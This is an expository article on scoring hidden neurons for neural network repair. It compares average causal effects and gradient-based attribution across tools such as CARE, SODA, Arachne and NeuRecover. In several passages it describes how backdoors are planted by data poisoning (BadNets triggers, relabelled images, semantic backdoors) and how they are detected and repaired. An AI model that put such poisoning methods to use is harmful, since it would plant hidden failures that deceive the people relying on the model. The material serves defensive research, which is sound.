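# Average causal effect and gradient-based attribution for finding the neurons behind a neural network's defects

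## Hidden neurons, defects and the search for the neurons to change

Average causal effect and gradient-based attribution are two ways of scoring how much each hidden neuron in a trained neural network contributes to a fault in the network's behaviour. Engineers use these scores in neural network repair, where they try to remove the fault by changing only a small part of the network. They calculate a neuron's average causal effect by setting the neuron to a chosen value, running the network on many inputs and averaging the effect on the fault. They calculate its gradient score by differentiating an output of the network with respect to the neuron's value. The two methods can rank different neurons highest, and researchers disagree about which ranking a repair should follow.

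A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by way of many small units, the neurons, which sit in layers. The neurons of the input layer hold the data, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a census record. The neurons of the output layer hold the answer, usually one score per possible label. Any neuron in between is a hidden neuron. It takes the values of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each value by a number called a weight, adds up the products and one further constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function σ:

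a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A training algorithm sets the weights beforehand by adjusting all of them in small steps until the network's answers fit a large collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

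This way of building a system makes its faults hard to locate. Programmers find bugs with a standard technique called fault localization, which *FairFLRep* (2025), a work on repairing unfair networks, describes. They run many tests and treat a statement as suspicious if the failing tests execute it often and the passing tests seldom do. That works because a program takes different routes on different inputs. In a plain layered network, every neuron computes a value on every input, whether the output is right or wrong, and no single line contains the mistake. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, observe that a wrong decision can easily be the collective result of all the neurons, and that blaming all of them is unlikely to help anyone fix it. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, add that the properties of the input data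 and the interactions among neurons also help produce errors. For a network, then, fault localization means choosing which neurons or weights a repair may change, and there may be several good choices or none.

### Three defects

Sun and colleagues built a repair tool, CARE, and tried it on three kinds of defect, of which unfairness is the simplest to state. They trained a network with five hidden layers on Census Income, a dataset of 32,561 training records with 13 features each, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If changing only the gender in a record changes the network's score, gender caused the change. Over the whole population, the probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, above the 1-point limit that the researchers chose for illustration and thought too strict for real use. CARE uses this gap between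 groups to decide whether the network needs repair, and it uses the score difference between paired records that differ only in gender to look for the neurons to change. The group gap can be small even when the differences within pairs are large, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the average.

A backdoor is a defect that somebody plants. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), an overview of such attacks, describes an early one called BadNets, in which the attacker picks a target label and a trigger pattern, adds the trigger to randomly drawn training images, and changes the labels of those images to the target. The network then learns to associate the trigger with the target label while also learning its normal task. In the traffic-sign experiments of *BadNets* (2017), the networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. They were about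 as accurate on clean images as an untampered network, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Sun and colleagues used a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. With it, each of their three networks, which classified traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing, gave the attacker's label in over 98% of cases.

The third defect is a broken safety rule in a network built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks of 300 hidden neurons each. Each network receives five readings, among them the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. One rule allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in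 a range of encounters where the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that, given enough time, either finds an input that breaks such a rule or proves that none exists. It found an input that breaks this rule after about eleven hours of computing.

For each defect, the defect measure y is a number calculated from the network's outputs. For unfairness, y is the gap between the two scores of a pair. For a backdoor, it is the score of the attacker's label, and for the safety rule, it is a score for the advice in question.

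### Repair, and why the choice of neurons matters

The obvious remedy is more training, and that was the plan for the ACAS Xu network. Sun and colleagues object that retraining can be difficult and expensive, and that it comes with no guarantee that the unwanted behaviour is gone afterwards. Repair in their sense works on the existing network and has three steps. The engineer measures the defect, chooses the neurons, and changes the weights of those neurons while watching that the network stays accurate. A later tool, SHARPEN, comes with a compact statement of the goal, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, write as two conditions on the repaired network f′:

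V(f′) ≤ τ and accuracy(f′) ≥ accuracy(f) − ε

Here V is the overall rate or degree of violation, τ is the highest V the engineer will accept, and ε is how much accuracy the engineer will give up.

In CARE the three steps look like this. The tool checks the property and stops if it already holds. Otherwise it scores every hidden neuron and keeps the top 10%, which in the census network came to 13 neurons. It then searches for new weights with particle swarm optimization, a method that moves a set of candidate solutions (twenty, in this case) through the space of possible weights and pulls each one towards the best point it has visited and the best point any of them has visited. The search minimizes a weighted sum:

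(1 − α) × violation + α × (1 − accuracy)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to accuracy. With α at 0.8, the search on the census network reduced the gender gap to 0.70 points, while accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

The choice of neurons limits how well the last step can work, for two reasons. First, a search over all the weights can be too large. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and the traffic-sign network had 107,595 neurons. When Sun and colleagues let the search change all the weights in the same amount of time as before, it failed to converge, and accuracy on the fairness tasks fell by 20 points on average. Second, a neuron that has little to do with the defect usually contributes to the network's correct answers. In the same experiments, choosing neurons at random lowered accuracy by as much as 19 points. Trying every possible choice is infeasible,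 since there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to pick 13 of the census network's 139 neurons. Repair tools therefore score neurons one at a time and take those with the highest scores, so the repair depends on how the score is calculated.

All this assumes that a small set of neurons can cause most of a defect. *BadNets* provides direct evidence of this for backdoors. It reports that some neurons in the last convolutional layer (a layer that scans an image for local patterns) encode whether the trigger is present, while the backdoor does not affect the other neurons in that layer. The case is weaker for unfairness, which nobody planted. The network learned it from thousands of records, so it could well be spread over many neurons. Sun and colleagues found a few neurons with outstanding scores in the census network, such as the eleventh in the third hidden layer, but this evidence comes from one network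 and relies on their own score.

### The network as a causal model

Finding the neurons that cause a defect requires a definition of "cause" that applies to neurons. The repair literature takes this definition from the structural causal model, a framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside the model, and an equation computes each of the others from the variables that directly determine it.

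Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medicine. Age affects a patient's heart rate and cholesterol, whether the patient takes the medicine, and, directly, recovery. If the patients who took the medicine recovered faster, the reason may be that they were younger. Hospital records alone mix the effect of the medicine with the effect of age. Separating the two requires asking what would happen if someone assigned the medicine regardless of age, and Pearl's do-operator expresses this kind of intervention. Writing do(medicine = 1) means replacing the equation that normally determines who takes the medicine with the constant 1 and leaving every other equation unchanged. If recovery then differs between do(medicine = 1) and do(medicine = 0), age cannot explain the difference, because it no longer affects who takes the medicine.

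A neural network already has this form. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call the translation trivial. The input comes from outside, each activation is a variable, and the weights, the biases and σ make up the equations. The intervention do(x = β) forces neuron x to the value β while the rest of the network computes as usual. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network that evaluates a logical formula and answers "true" when its output is above zero. On the input (0, 1), its two hidden neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". With the same input and the second neuron unchanged, forcing the first neuron to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, so the answer becomes "true".

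Intervening on a neuron in an artificial network takes a line of code. Doctors and economists have to guess at the equations, and many of the interventions they would like to make are expensive or forbidden. Neuroscientists could not directly control chosen neurons until they had techniques such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically targeted cells. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents optogenetics as the forerunner of causal methods for artificial networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies how language models compensate for damage to their own layers, describes causal analysis of these models as "almost the opposite" of most real-world causal analysis, because the model is known with certainty and an experimenter can read every variable and chain as many interventions as needed. The difficulty is that the model has an enormous number of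 parameters with no obvious meaning.

There is also no noise inside the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that the input and the intervention fully determine the output. One can also run the same input with and without the intervention, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) relies on such counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened to the same input had the neuron taken another value. Averaging over a sample of inputs brings back uncertainty, and the average depends on which inputs and forced values are used.

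The model describes only the inside of the network. It can show that raising a neuron's activation widens the gap between the network's predictions for men and women, but not whether gender affects income in the world or why training produced that neuron.

### Three questions about a neuron

The do-operator lets us separate three questions that are easily confused when people call a neuron "responsible" for a defect: whether the neuron is active when the defect occurs, whether a small change in its activation would alter the output, and what happens to the defect if the neuron is set to an entirely different value.

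A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Let the defect measure be y = max(0, h − 2), where h is the activation of one hidden neuron, and suppose that h = 1 on some input. The neuron is active, but a small change in h has no effect because y stays at zero until h passes 2. Setting h to 5 raises y to 3. Now add a second neuron with an activation of 4, whose outgoing weights are all zero. It is more active than the first, but setting its activation to any other value leaves y unchanged.

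Only the first question is about co-occurrence. An engineer can answer it by comparing activations on good and bad inputs, but this comparison has the same weakness as the hospital records. A neuron may be active when the defect occurs but contribute nothing to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues designed SHARPEN's localization step partly to distinguish neurons that are merely active from those that induce the error. The engineer can use gradient scores to answer the second question and the average causal effect to answer the third.

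Sun and colleagues build CARE on the third question and reject gradients as a guide to repair. They argue that a gradient-based method "draws conclusion based on statistical correlations" and so does not suit a search for the neurons that cause a defect. They don't derive this claim, but they report repair experiments in which gradients often did worse. However, just before making the claim, they describe the same method as measuring how much perturbing a neuron would affect the output, which sounds much more like an intervention than a correlation.

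Chattopadhyay and colleagues, on whose work CARE draws, had already written that gradients fail to capture the causal influence of an input on an output. But they made the charge of mapping correlations against methods that fit a regression to the network's behaviour, and a page later they treated gradients as a special case of an individual causal effect. By 2025, Vares and Johnson were extending the criticism to conventional repair in general, including fine-tuning and weight pruning. They also made a different complaint, that networks themselves learn correlations instead of causes. This second complaint is often fair, since a network trained on census records may well have learned that gender is correlated with income. But it concerns the relation between the network and the world, and doesn't settle whether the derivative of an output with respect to a neuron describes a correlation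 or an effect.

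## Measuring a neuron's average causal effect on a defect

The average causal effect (ACE) comes from experiments with two conditions. In the medicine example, let x be 1 for a patient who takes the medicine and 0 for one who doesn't, and let y measure recovery. Then

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

Each term is an interventional expectation, the average of y after setting x to the same value for the whole population. In a network, the population is a collection of inputs. To calculate one term, an engineer runs the network on each input with the neuron held at the chosen value, then averages y over the inputs.

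A ReLU neuron can take any value from zero upwards, and few hidden neurons of any kind have two natural settings to compare. The engineer therefore has to choose which value to force and what to compare the result with. Either choice can change which neurons rank highest.

### A baseline for continuous neurons

Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep the first term of the formula and replace the second with a baseline:

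ACE(α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline(x)

Their baseline is the interventional expectation averaged over the neuron's whole range, with every value equally likely. They would have preferred a reference point on the network's decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral. They avoided a fixed reference such as zero because earlier work had shown that scores based on one are sensitive to how the inputs are shifted and scaled. An engineer who knows the domain well can still substitute a single meaningful value.

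Suppose that forcing x to α gives an average y of 0.3 + 0.2α, and that x ranges from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0.4, so ACE(0) is −0.1 and ACE(1) is +0.1. If x had no effect on y, the ACE would be zero everywhere.

The result is a curve with one value for each α. It always averages to zero over the range because the baseline subtracted from each value is the average over that range. Ranking neurons therefore requires reducing each curve to a single number, such as its largest absolute value. The full curve can be more informative. For a network that identifies three species of iris from flower measurements, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that small petal widths favoured one species, moderate widths the second and large widths the third.

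Calculating the curve directly is slow. With 10,000 inputs and 20 values of α, a single neuron needs 200,000 runs of the network. The shortcut in the 2019 method is to run the network on the average input and then correct for the variation around it. Let f be the function from inputs to y, and let μ be the average input with the entry for x replaced by α. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates f near μ:

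f(z) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(z − μ) + ½(z − μ)ᵀ∇²f(μ)(z − μ)

Here ∇f holds the first derivatives of f and ∇²f the second derivatives. Averaging over the inputs removes the middle term, because z is equal to μ on average. What remains is

E[y | do(x = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) C)

C is the covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The row and column of C that belong to x are zero because x no longer varies. The correction is necessary even with one variable. If f(z) = z² and z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, f(μ) is 0 but the true average is 1. The second derivative is 2 and the variance is 1, so the correction, which is half their product, adds the missing 1.

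The engineer calculates the means and covariances only once, from the training data. This assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, so setting one to a fixed value doesn't change the distribution of the others. A further approximation avoids computing the whole matrix of second derivatives, which cut the time for one calculation on a network for handwritten digits from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

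The expansion also assumes that the network's activation functions are smooth. In a network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction disappears and the estimate is the output for the average input. Because the shortcut estimates an average causal effect from derivatives, causal and gradient methods are less distinct than their names suggest.

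Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the expectation at evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to the results, using a Bayesian procedure to choose its degree. Integrating the polynomial over the range of α gives the baseline. The engineer can then calculate the ACE at any α without running the network again. Where the fit is very uncertain, more values of α may be needed.

They also checked the scores on a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item. The first three items of each sequence carried the information about its class, and their ACE scores were 0.48, 0.72 and 0. The zero was consistent with the network ignoring the third item, since replacing that item with noise changed none of its answers in a million test sequences. The second item scored higher than the first, but noise in it changed only 9 answers, while noise in the first changed 1,956. The scores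 and the noise test can disagree because a change in the output's value doesn't always change the final answer.

All these scores are for input neurons. The 2019 method substitutes each layer's equations into the next until only a function from inputs to outputs is left, which removes the hidden neurons from the causal model. It can show that petal width matters to the network, but not which hidden neuron makes it matter. Since neurons in the same layer of a plain network don't affect each other, one could treat a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network and apply the same mathematics there, but CARE uses a simpler method.

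### CARE's score for hidden neurons

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for departing from the binary definition: neurons mostly take continuous values, and a repair is concerned with a defect, which need not be a single output. Their score for a hidden neuron x is

score(x) = E[y | do(x = β)]

where y is the defect measure. Writing fₜ(z) for the network's score for class t on input z, the three defect measures introduced earlier become:

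- for fairness, y = |fₜ(z) − fₜ(z′)|, where t is the favourable class and z and z′ are two records that differ only in the protected feature, such as gender;
- for a backdoor, y = fₜ(z), where t is the attacker's label;
- for safety, y = fₜ(z), where t is the desirable advice.

The algorithm goes through the hidden neurons one at a time. It holds each neuron at β, runs the network on sampled inputs and averages y. After scoring every neuron, it sorts them to find the top 10%. For the census network, CARE generated 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds, less than a second per neuron. The time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which becomes a serious problem in large models.

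The average also depends on the inputs. In the fairness experiments, Sun and colleagues assumed that the features were independent and drew them from normal distributions, so some sampled records may combine ages, jobs and qualifications that rarely occur together in a real census. For backdoors, they allow either clean inputs or inputs with the trigger. In their image networks, they repaired only the dense layers, where each neuron receives values from every neuron in the previous layer.

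### Levels and changes

CARE's score has no second term. It is the level of the defect when the neuron is at β, with nothing subtracted for the level when the neuron is somewhere else. A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Let

y = 0.1 + 0.4q + 0.02p

and suppose that q is normally 1 and p is normally 0, so that y is normally 0.50. Most of the defect comes from q. Setting p to 1 gives y = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.52, while setting q to 1 changes nothing and leaves y at 0.50. CARE's score with β = 1 therefore puts p first, even though moving p from 0 to 1 adds only 0.02 to the defect and moving q from 0 to 1 adds 0.40.

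| Score | p | q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | p |
| Level at β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p |
| Level averaged over β from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | p |
| Change from β = 0 to β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | q |
| Level at β = 1 minus the average over the range | 0.01 | 0.20 | q |

The bottom row uses the baseline of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which is different for each neuron and so can alter the order.

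CARE's ranking can be read more charitably as ordering neurons by how much forcing them to β raises the defect above normal. Subtracting the untouched network's average defect, E[y], from every score gives this increase without changing the order, because E[y] is the same for every neuron. On this reading, p comes first because it can make the defect slightly worse, and q comes second because it is already at β. A neuron that would reduce the defect if forced to β goes to the bottom of the list, however large the reduction.

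This can be useful for finding a backdoor. Suppose a neuron detects the trigger and is inactive on clean images. If CARE uses clean images and a high β, forcing the neuron on raises the score of the attacker's label, so the neuron ranks higher. The test is much weaker on triggered images, because the neuron is already on and the attacker's label already has a high score.

So a lot depends on β, but Sun and colleagues give neither a value nor a rule for choosing one. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later described CARE's score as an average over several sampled values of β. That paper has the same first author, so CARE was probably meant to work this way. Averaging over β doesn't solve the problem of the missing baseline, as the third row of the table shows. The code's public description (sunbingsmu, *care*) names the script that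 performs the causal analysis but doesn't give a value for β or the direction of the sort.

For the safety measure, y is the score of the desirable advice. The ACAS Xu networks recommend the advice with the lowest score, which is why the rule described earlier requires the score of "clear of conflict" or "weak left" to be the minimum. The published algorithm sorts all three kinds of score in the same way and keeps the top 10%. If CARE uses the networks' raw scores, a high y is bad, and the sort correctly favours the neurons that work against the desirable advice. If CARE first converts the scores so that higher is better, the sort favours the neurons that promote that advice. The paper calls y a "prediction value", which fits either reading. Neurons that promote the desirable advice aren't the cause of the defect, though they might still be useful to a repair, since the weight search could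 strengthen them.

### Which value to force

Engineers commonly set a neuron to zero, to its mean, to a series of values across its range, or to the value it takes on another input. These interventions measure different effects. The first two are forms of ablation, which removes the neuron's information.

Zero is a natural value for a ReLU neuron, but less so for a neuron that is always active or an activation function that never returns zero. Forcing a neuron to a value that the network never produces can create effects that never occur in use. In the example above, setting q to zero lowers y by 0.40.

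Setting a neuron to its mean keeps it at its typical level and removes only its variation across inputs. If q is 1 on every input, its mean is 1 and setting it there changes nothing. This correctly shows that variation in q has no effect on the defect, but it would be a poor reason to leave q out of a repair, because q contributes 0.40 to the defect on every input.

Sweeping a neuron across its range reveals effects that can't be seen by testing a single value. In the earlier example with y = max(0, h − 2) and h = 1, forcing h to 0, 1 or 2 leaves y at zero, so an engineer who tried only zero and the mean would conclude that h is harmless. A sweep from 0 to 5 shows y rising once h exceeds 2 and gives an average y of 0.9. The sweep requires one set of runs for each value, and the engineer must still decide how far the range extends.

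The range is the weak point for a hidden backdoor, because the defender may have no inputs that activate it. This is the problem behind SODA, the tool that Sun and colleagues presented in 2024. It looks for semantic backdoors, in which the attacker relabels training images that share some natural feature, for example by labelling green cars as frogs, without altering the images themselves. The neurons responsible may stay silent on all the clean images that the defender has, so values sampled from the observed range might never reach the level that sets off the backdoor. SODA instead adds a constant to the neuron's own value on each input, and its score is the absolute difference from the untouched network:

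score(x) = |E[y] − E[y | do(x = x′)]|, with x′ = ax + b

In the experiments, a and b were both 1, so a neuron at 0 went to 1 and a neuron at 3 went to 4. This needs only one forced value per input, and it includes a reference level. In the example with p and q, it gives 0.02 for p and 0.40 for q, which is the sensible order. But it is arbitrary in its own way, because adding 1 is a huge change for a neuron that varies between 0 and 0.1 and a trivial one for a neuron that varies between 0 and 100.

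Sun and colleagues tested SODA's score on 14 networks with backdoors. They called a neuron "guilty" if its activation stood out on infected images but not on clean ones, and "benign" if it stood out only on clean images. Using clean images alone, the score picked out 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones. Influence estimation, which normally measures the impact of individual training examples but which they adapted to neurons, picked out 63.2% of the guilty neurons and 76.4% of the benign ones. Because the neurons were labeled by their activation, the test shows that the score can use clean images to find neurons that respond to the trigger, but not that those neurons cause the misclassification.

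In activation patching, the engineer runs the network on one input, records the neuron's activation, and then runs the network on a second input with the neuron forced to the recorded value. The forced value therefore depends on the pair of inputs instead of being a single β. The network has produced that value before, although perhaps never alongside the other activations in the second run. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as gender, patching measures the effect that difference has through the neuron.

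### Total, direct and indirect effects

When an engineer forces a neuron to a new value, the network recalculates every later neuron that depends on it, so the ACE measures the neuron's total effect on the defect along all paths to the output. Suppose x feeds two later neurons, u and v, which both copy its value, and y = u − v. Changing x from 0 to 1 also changes u and v but leaves y at zero, so x has no effect, although u and v have effects of 1 and −1. If instead x feeds only u, and y = u, then x and u each have an effect of 1. Both scores are correct, but they add up to 2 even though y can change by only 1. A list of the top 10% of neurons may therefore contain several from one chain, when repairing any one of them might be enough.

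A related question is how much of an input's effect on the output goes through a particular neuron. Statisticians call the study of such questions causal mediation analysis. In their standard example, a drug affects a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, and the effect that goes through it is the drug's indirect effect.

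Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to gender bias in language models, mainly versions of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI that predicts the next word of a text. Their defect measure for the prompt "The nurse said that" is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14, where an unbiased model would give 1. After they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. They define the total effect of the replacement as the proportional change in y:

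total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To see how much of this goes through a neuron z, they make two more interventions. For the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt but give z the value it has when the prompt says "man". The rest of the network still processes "nurse", so any change in y must come from z and the later neurons it affects. If this doubled y from 0.14 to 0.28, for instance, z's indirect effect would be 1. For the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but hold z at its "nurse" value, so the change reaches the output only by routes that avoid z. Averaging the indirect effect over many prompts gives an average causal effect in which the value given to z comes from a matched input.

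In these models, Vig and colleagues found that much of the bias passed through relatively few components, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reduce it by repairing a few neurons. They also found that some components amplified each other's effects, so scoring them one at a time would understate their combined effect. Finally, the total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they considered surprising because this need not hold in a nonlinear network. For example, if an output changed only when z and the rest of the network changed together, the direct and indirect effects would both be zero, however large the total effect was. The three findings also held for two other models that predict the next word and, less strongly, for three models that fill in missing words.

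In terms of mediation analysis, CARE's fairness score is a kind of direct effect, but finding the neurons that carry the bias requires the indirect effect. The definition of y fixes the neuron at the same β for both records in a pair, one for a man and one for a woman, so the neuron can't pass on any difference between them. The remaining gap is the effect of gender through all the other routes.

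Suppose a network's score for a favourable prediction is 0.5 + 0.3a + 0.01b, where neurons a and b are both 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The man's score is 0.31 higher than the woman's, and 0.30 of that gap comes from a. Forcing a to the same value β in both runs reduces the gap to 0.01, while forcing b reduces it only to 0.30. If CARE keeps the neurons with the highest scores, it ranks b first. Patching ranks a first, because replacing a's value in the man's record with its value in the woman's reduces the gap by 0.30, while doing the same with b reduces it by 0.01.

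The baseline from the 2019 method gives both neurons a score of zero, because the gap is the same at every β and the method subtracts its average over the range. Comparing with the untouched network separates them, with scores of |0.31 − 0.01| = 0.30 for a and |0.31 − 0.30| = 0.01 for b.

In a real network, forcing a neuron to β can also make later neurons more or less sensitive to gender, so a high score may identify a neuron that amplifies a bias carried by others. Changing that neuron's weights could also reduce the gap. CARE shrank the gender gap in the census network, but we can't tell from that result alone whether the 13 neurons it chose carried the bias, amplified it, or only gave the weight search enough adjustable weights to compensate for it.

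## Scoring neurons by gradient, and whether a gradient is only a correlation

Measuring an average causal effect takes a separate set of runs for every neuron. A gradient score replaces those runs with a derivative, which a program can calculate for all the neurons at once. The simplest gradient score is the derivative itself, ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the defect measure y changes as the neuron's activation x moves from its value on a given input. If x is 3 on some input and y = x² for that input, the derivative is 2x = 6, so raising x by 0.01 raises y by about 0.06.

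The derivatives come cheaply because a neuron affects the output only through the neurons it feeds. If it feeds neurons a₁, a₂ and so on, the chain rule gives

∂y/∂x = (∂y/∂a₁)(∂a₁/∂x) + (∂y/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂x) + …

When a₁ is a ReLU neuron, ∂a₁/∂x is the weight connecting x to a₁ if a₁ is active, and zero if it isn't. A program can therefore work backwards from the output to the input, using each layer's derivatives to calculate those of the layer before, until it has a derivative for every neuron. This backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary runs of the network, and every deep-learning library includes it because training depends on it.

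On the census network, with 139 hidden neurons and 12,400 samples, forcing each neuron in turn on every sample would take about 1.7 million runs for each value of β. Computing the derivatives takes one forward and one backward pass per sample. One backward pass is enough because there is only a single number, y, to differentiate. Separate scores for ten outputs would take ten backward passes per sample.

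### From a rate to an effect

A derivative is a rate, and a neuron with a high rate may have an activation close to zero. Activation times gradient turns the rate into an estimated amount. Write y(β) for the defect measure on one input with the neuron forced to β, and x₀ for the neuron's own activation on that input. The first-order Taylor expansion around x₀ is

y(β) ≈ y(x₀) + (β − x₀) · ∂y/∂x

with the derivative evaluated at x₀. Setting β to zero and rearranging gives

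y(x₀) − y(0) ≈ x₀ · ∂y/∂x

The left side is the part of the defect that disappears when an engineer sets the neuron to zero, and the right side is activation times gradient. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) justify their score with this derivation, replacing y with the probability of the answer. They call the score a first-order approximation of the neuron's causal effect. Computing the exact effects would require masking neurons one at a time, and large language models typically have millions.

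The estimate is exact if y is linear in x. In the example with y = x² and x₀ = 3, the estimate is 3 × 6 = 18, but setting the neuron to zero lowers y by only 9.

Attribution patching replaces zero with x₁, the neuron's activation on a second input:

y(x₁) − y(x₀) ≈ (x₁ − x₀) · ∂y/∂x

If x₁ is 2, the estimate is −6 and the true change is −5. The error is smaller because the move is shorter. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) apply the method to pairs of problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Their y is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. They say that the method approximates a neuron's causal role without testing it directly, and they follow it with ablations.

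In the biased network described earlier, attribution patching gives neurons a and b exactly the same scores as real patching, because the network's score is linear in both.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients deal with curvature by using the derivative at many points. The method was originally a way to score inputs. An engineer picks a reference input r, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from r to the actual input z. The score of input i is then

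IGᵢ = (zᵢ − rᵢ) × (average of ∂y/∂zᵢ along the line)

If x in the example were an input with a reference value of 0, its derivative would rise from 0 to 6 along the line. The average derivative is 3, and multiplying it by the change in x, also 3, gives the correct 9.

A hidden neuron doesn't move in a straight line, since its activation depends on the changing input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, solve this by using the chain rule to work out how much of each input's score passes through the neuron. They call the total over all inputs the neuron's conductance. Their formula was slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs simplifies. Multiplying the change in each input by its effect on the neuron and adding up the products gives the rate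 at which the neuron itself changes. If t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input,

conductance(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂x)(dx/dt) dt

In practice, a program divides the path into steps, multiplies the derivative at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and adds up the results. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), which applies the method to a model that ranks search results, gives the intuition that if the output stays constant while the input changes, the neurons that react to that change are not important to the decision. An alternative called internal influence averages the derivative but leaves out the change in the neuron's activation, so it ignores the scale of the activations, as Shrikumar and colleagues note.

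The conductances of the neurons in one layer add up to the difference in y between the actual input and the reference. This prevents double counting within a layer, but effects are still counted more than once across layers, because each layer's conductances add up to the same difference.

Conductance also differs from the effect of forcing one neuron to a set value, because all the neurons change together along the path. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well such scores predict the effects of ablations in a network for handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer that were furthest from their reference activations, set them back to those activations, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 457.9 for integrated gradients with ten steps and 457.3 for a single derivative multiplied by the change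 in activation. The ten-step version took 564 seconds, compared with 14 for the single derivative. The extra computation therefore didn't improve accuracy in this test, but they warn against expecting the same result elsewhere, because a single derivative is vulnerable to saturation, where a small change has no effect but a large one would.

### Gradients in repair: Arachne and NeuRecover

Arachne, which Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, repairs networks with particle swarm optimization, as CARE does. It chooses weights instead of neurons, and considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. For the weight wᵢⱼ from neuron i to output neuron j, it calculates the gradient loss on the inputs that the network gets wrong:

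∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oⱼ)(∂oⱼ/∂wᵢⱼ)

Here oⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and L is the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answer. Arachne keeps the weights with the highest gradient loss, 20 for each wrong input. It then calculates their forward impact, oᵢwᵢⱼ, the amount neuron i contributes to the sum in neuron j. Setting the weight to zero would remove exactly this amount, so forward impact measures an intervention's effect one step ahead.

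A weight with a large forward impact may have nothing to do with the mistake, so Sohn, Kang and Yoo treat gradient loss and forward impact as separate goals. Arachne selects the Pareto front, meaning the weights for which no other weight scores higher on both. If three weights have gradient losses of 5, 3 and 2 and forward impacts of 1, 4 and 3, Arachne selects the first two and drops the third, because the second scores higher on both.

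The researchers compared this selection with gradient loss alone and with random choice, trying to correct a single misclassified image in each of 30 attempts. On traffic signs, the full method corrected the image in 63% of attempts, gradient loss alone in 33% and random choice in none. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 37%, 23% and zero. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two alternatives selected one weight per wrong input, and so only one in each attempt, while a Pareto front can contain several. The front averaged about five weights in a later experiment with five wrong images. Some of Arachne's advantage may therefore come from having more weights to adjust.

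Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, reuse the two measures as "backward" and "forward" impact and extend them to all fully connected layers. They object that Arachne chooses weights by looking only at the network's mistakes, and so may select weights that its correct answers depend on. Their tool, NeuRecover, compares the network with a copy saved one round of training earlier. An input is "regressed" if the earlier copy got it right and the current network gets it wrong, and "improved" if the reverse is true. The tool selects

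W = (B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

B and F are the sets of weights with the largest backward and forward impacts on the regressed or improved inputs. W_diff is the set of weights that changed most between the two versions. The formula keeps weights that are in all three sets in the first bracket, then removes those that strongly affect the improved inputs. Tokui and colleagues report that NeuRecover often broke fewer than a quarter as many correct answers as Arachne.

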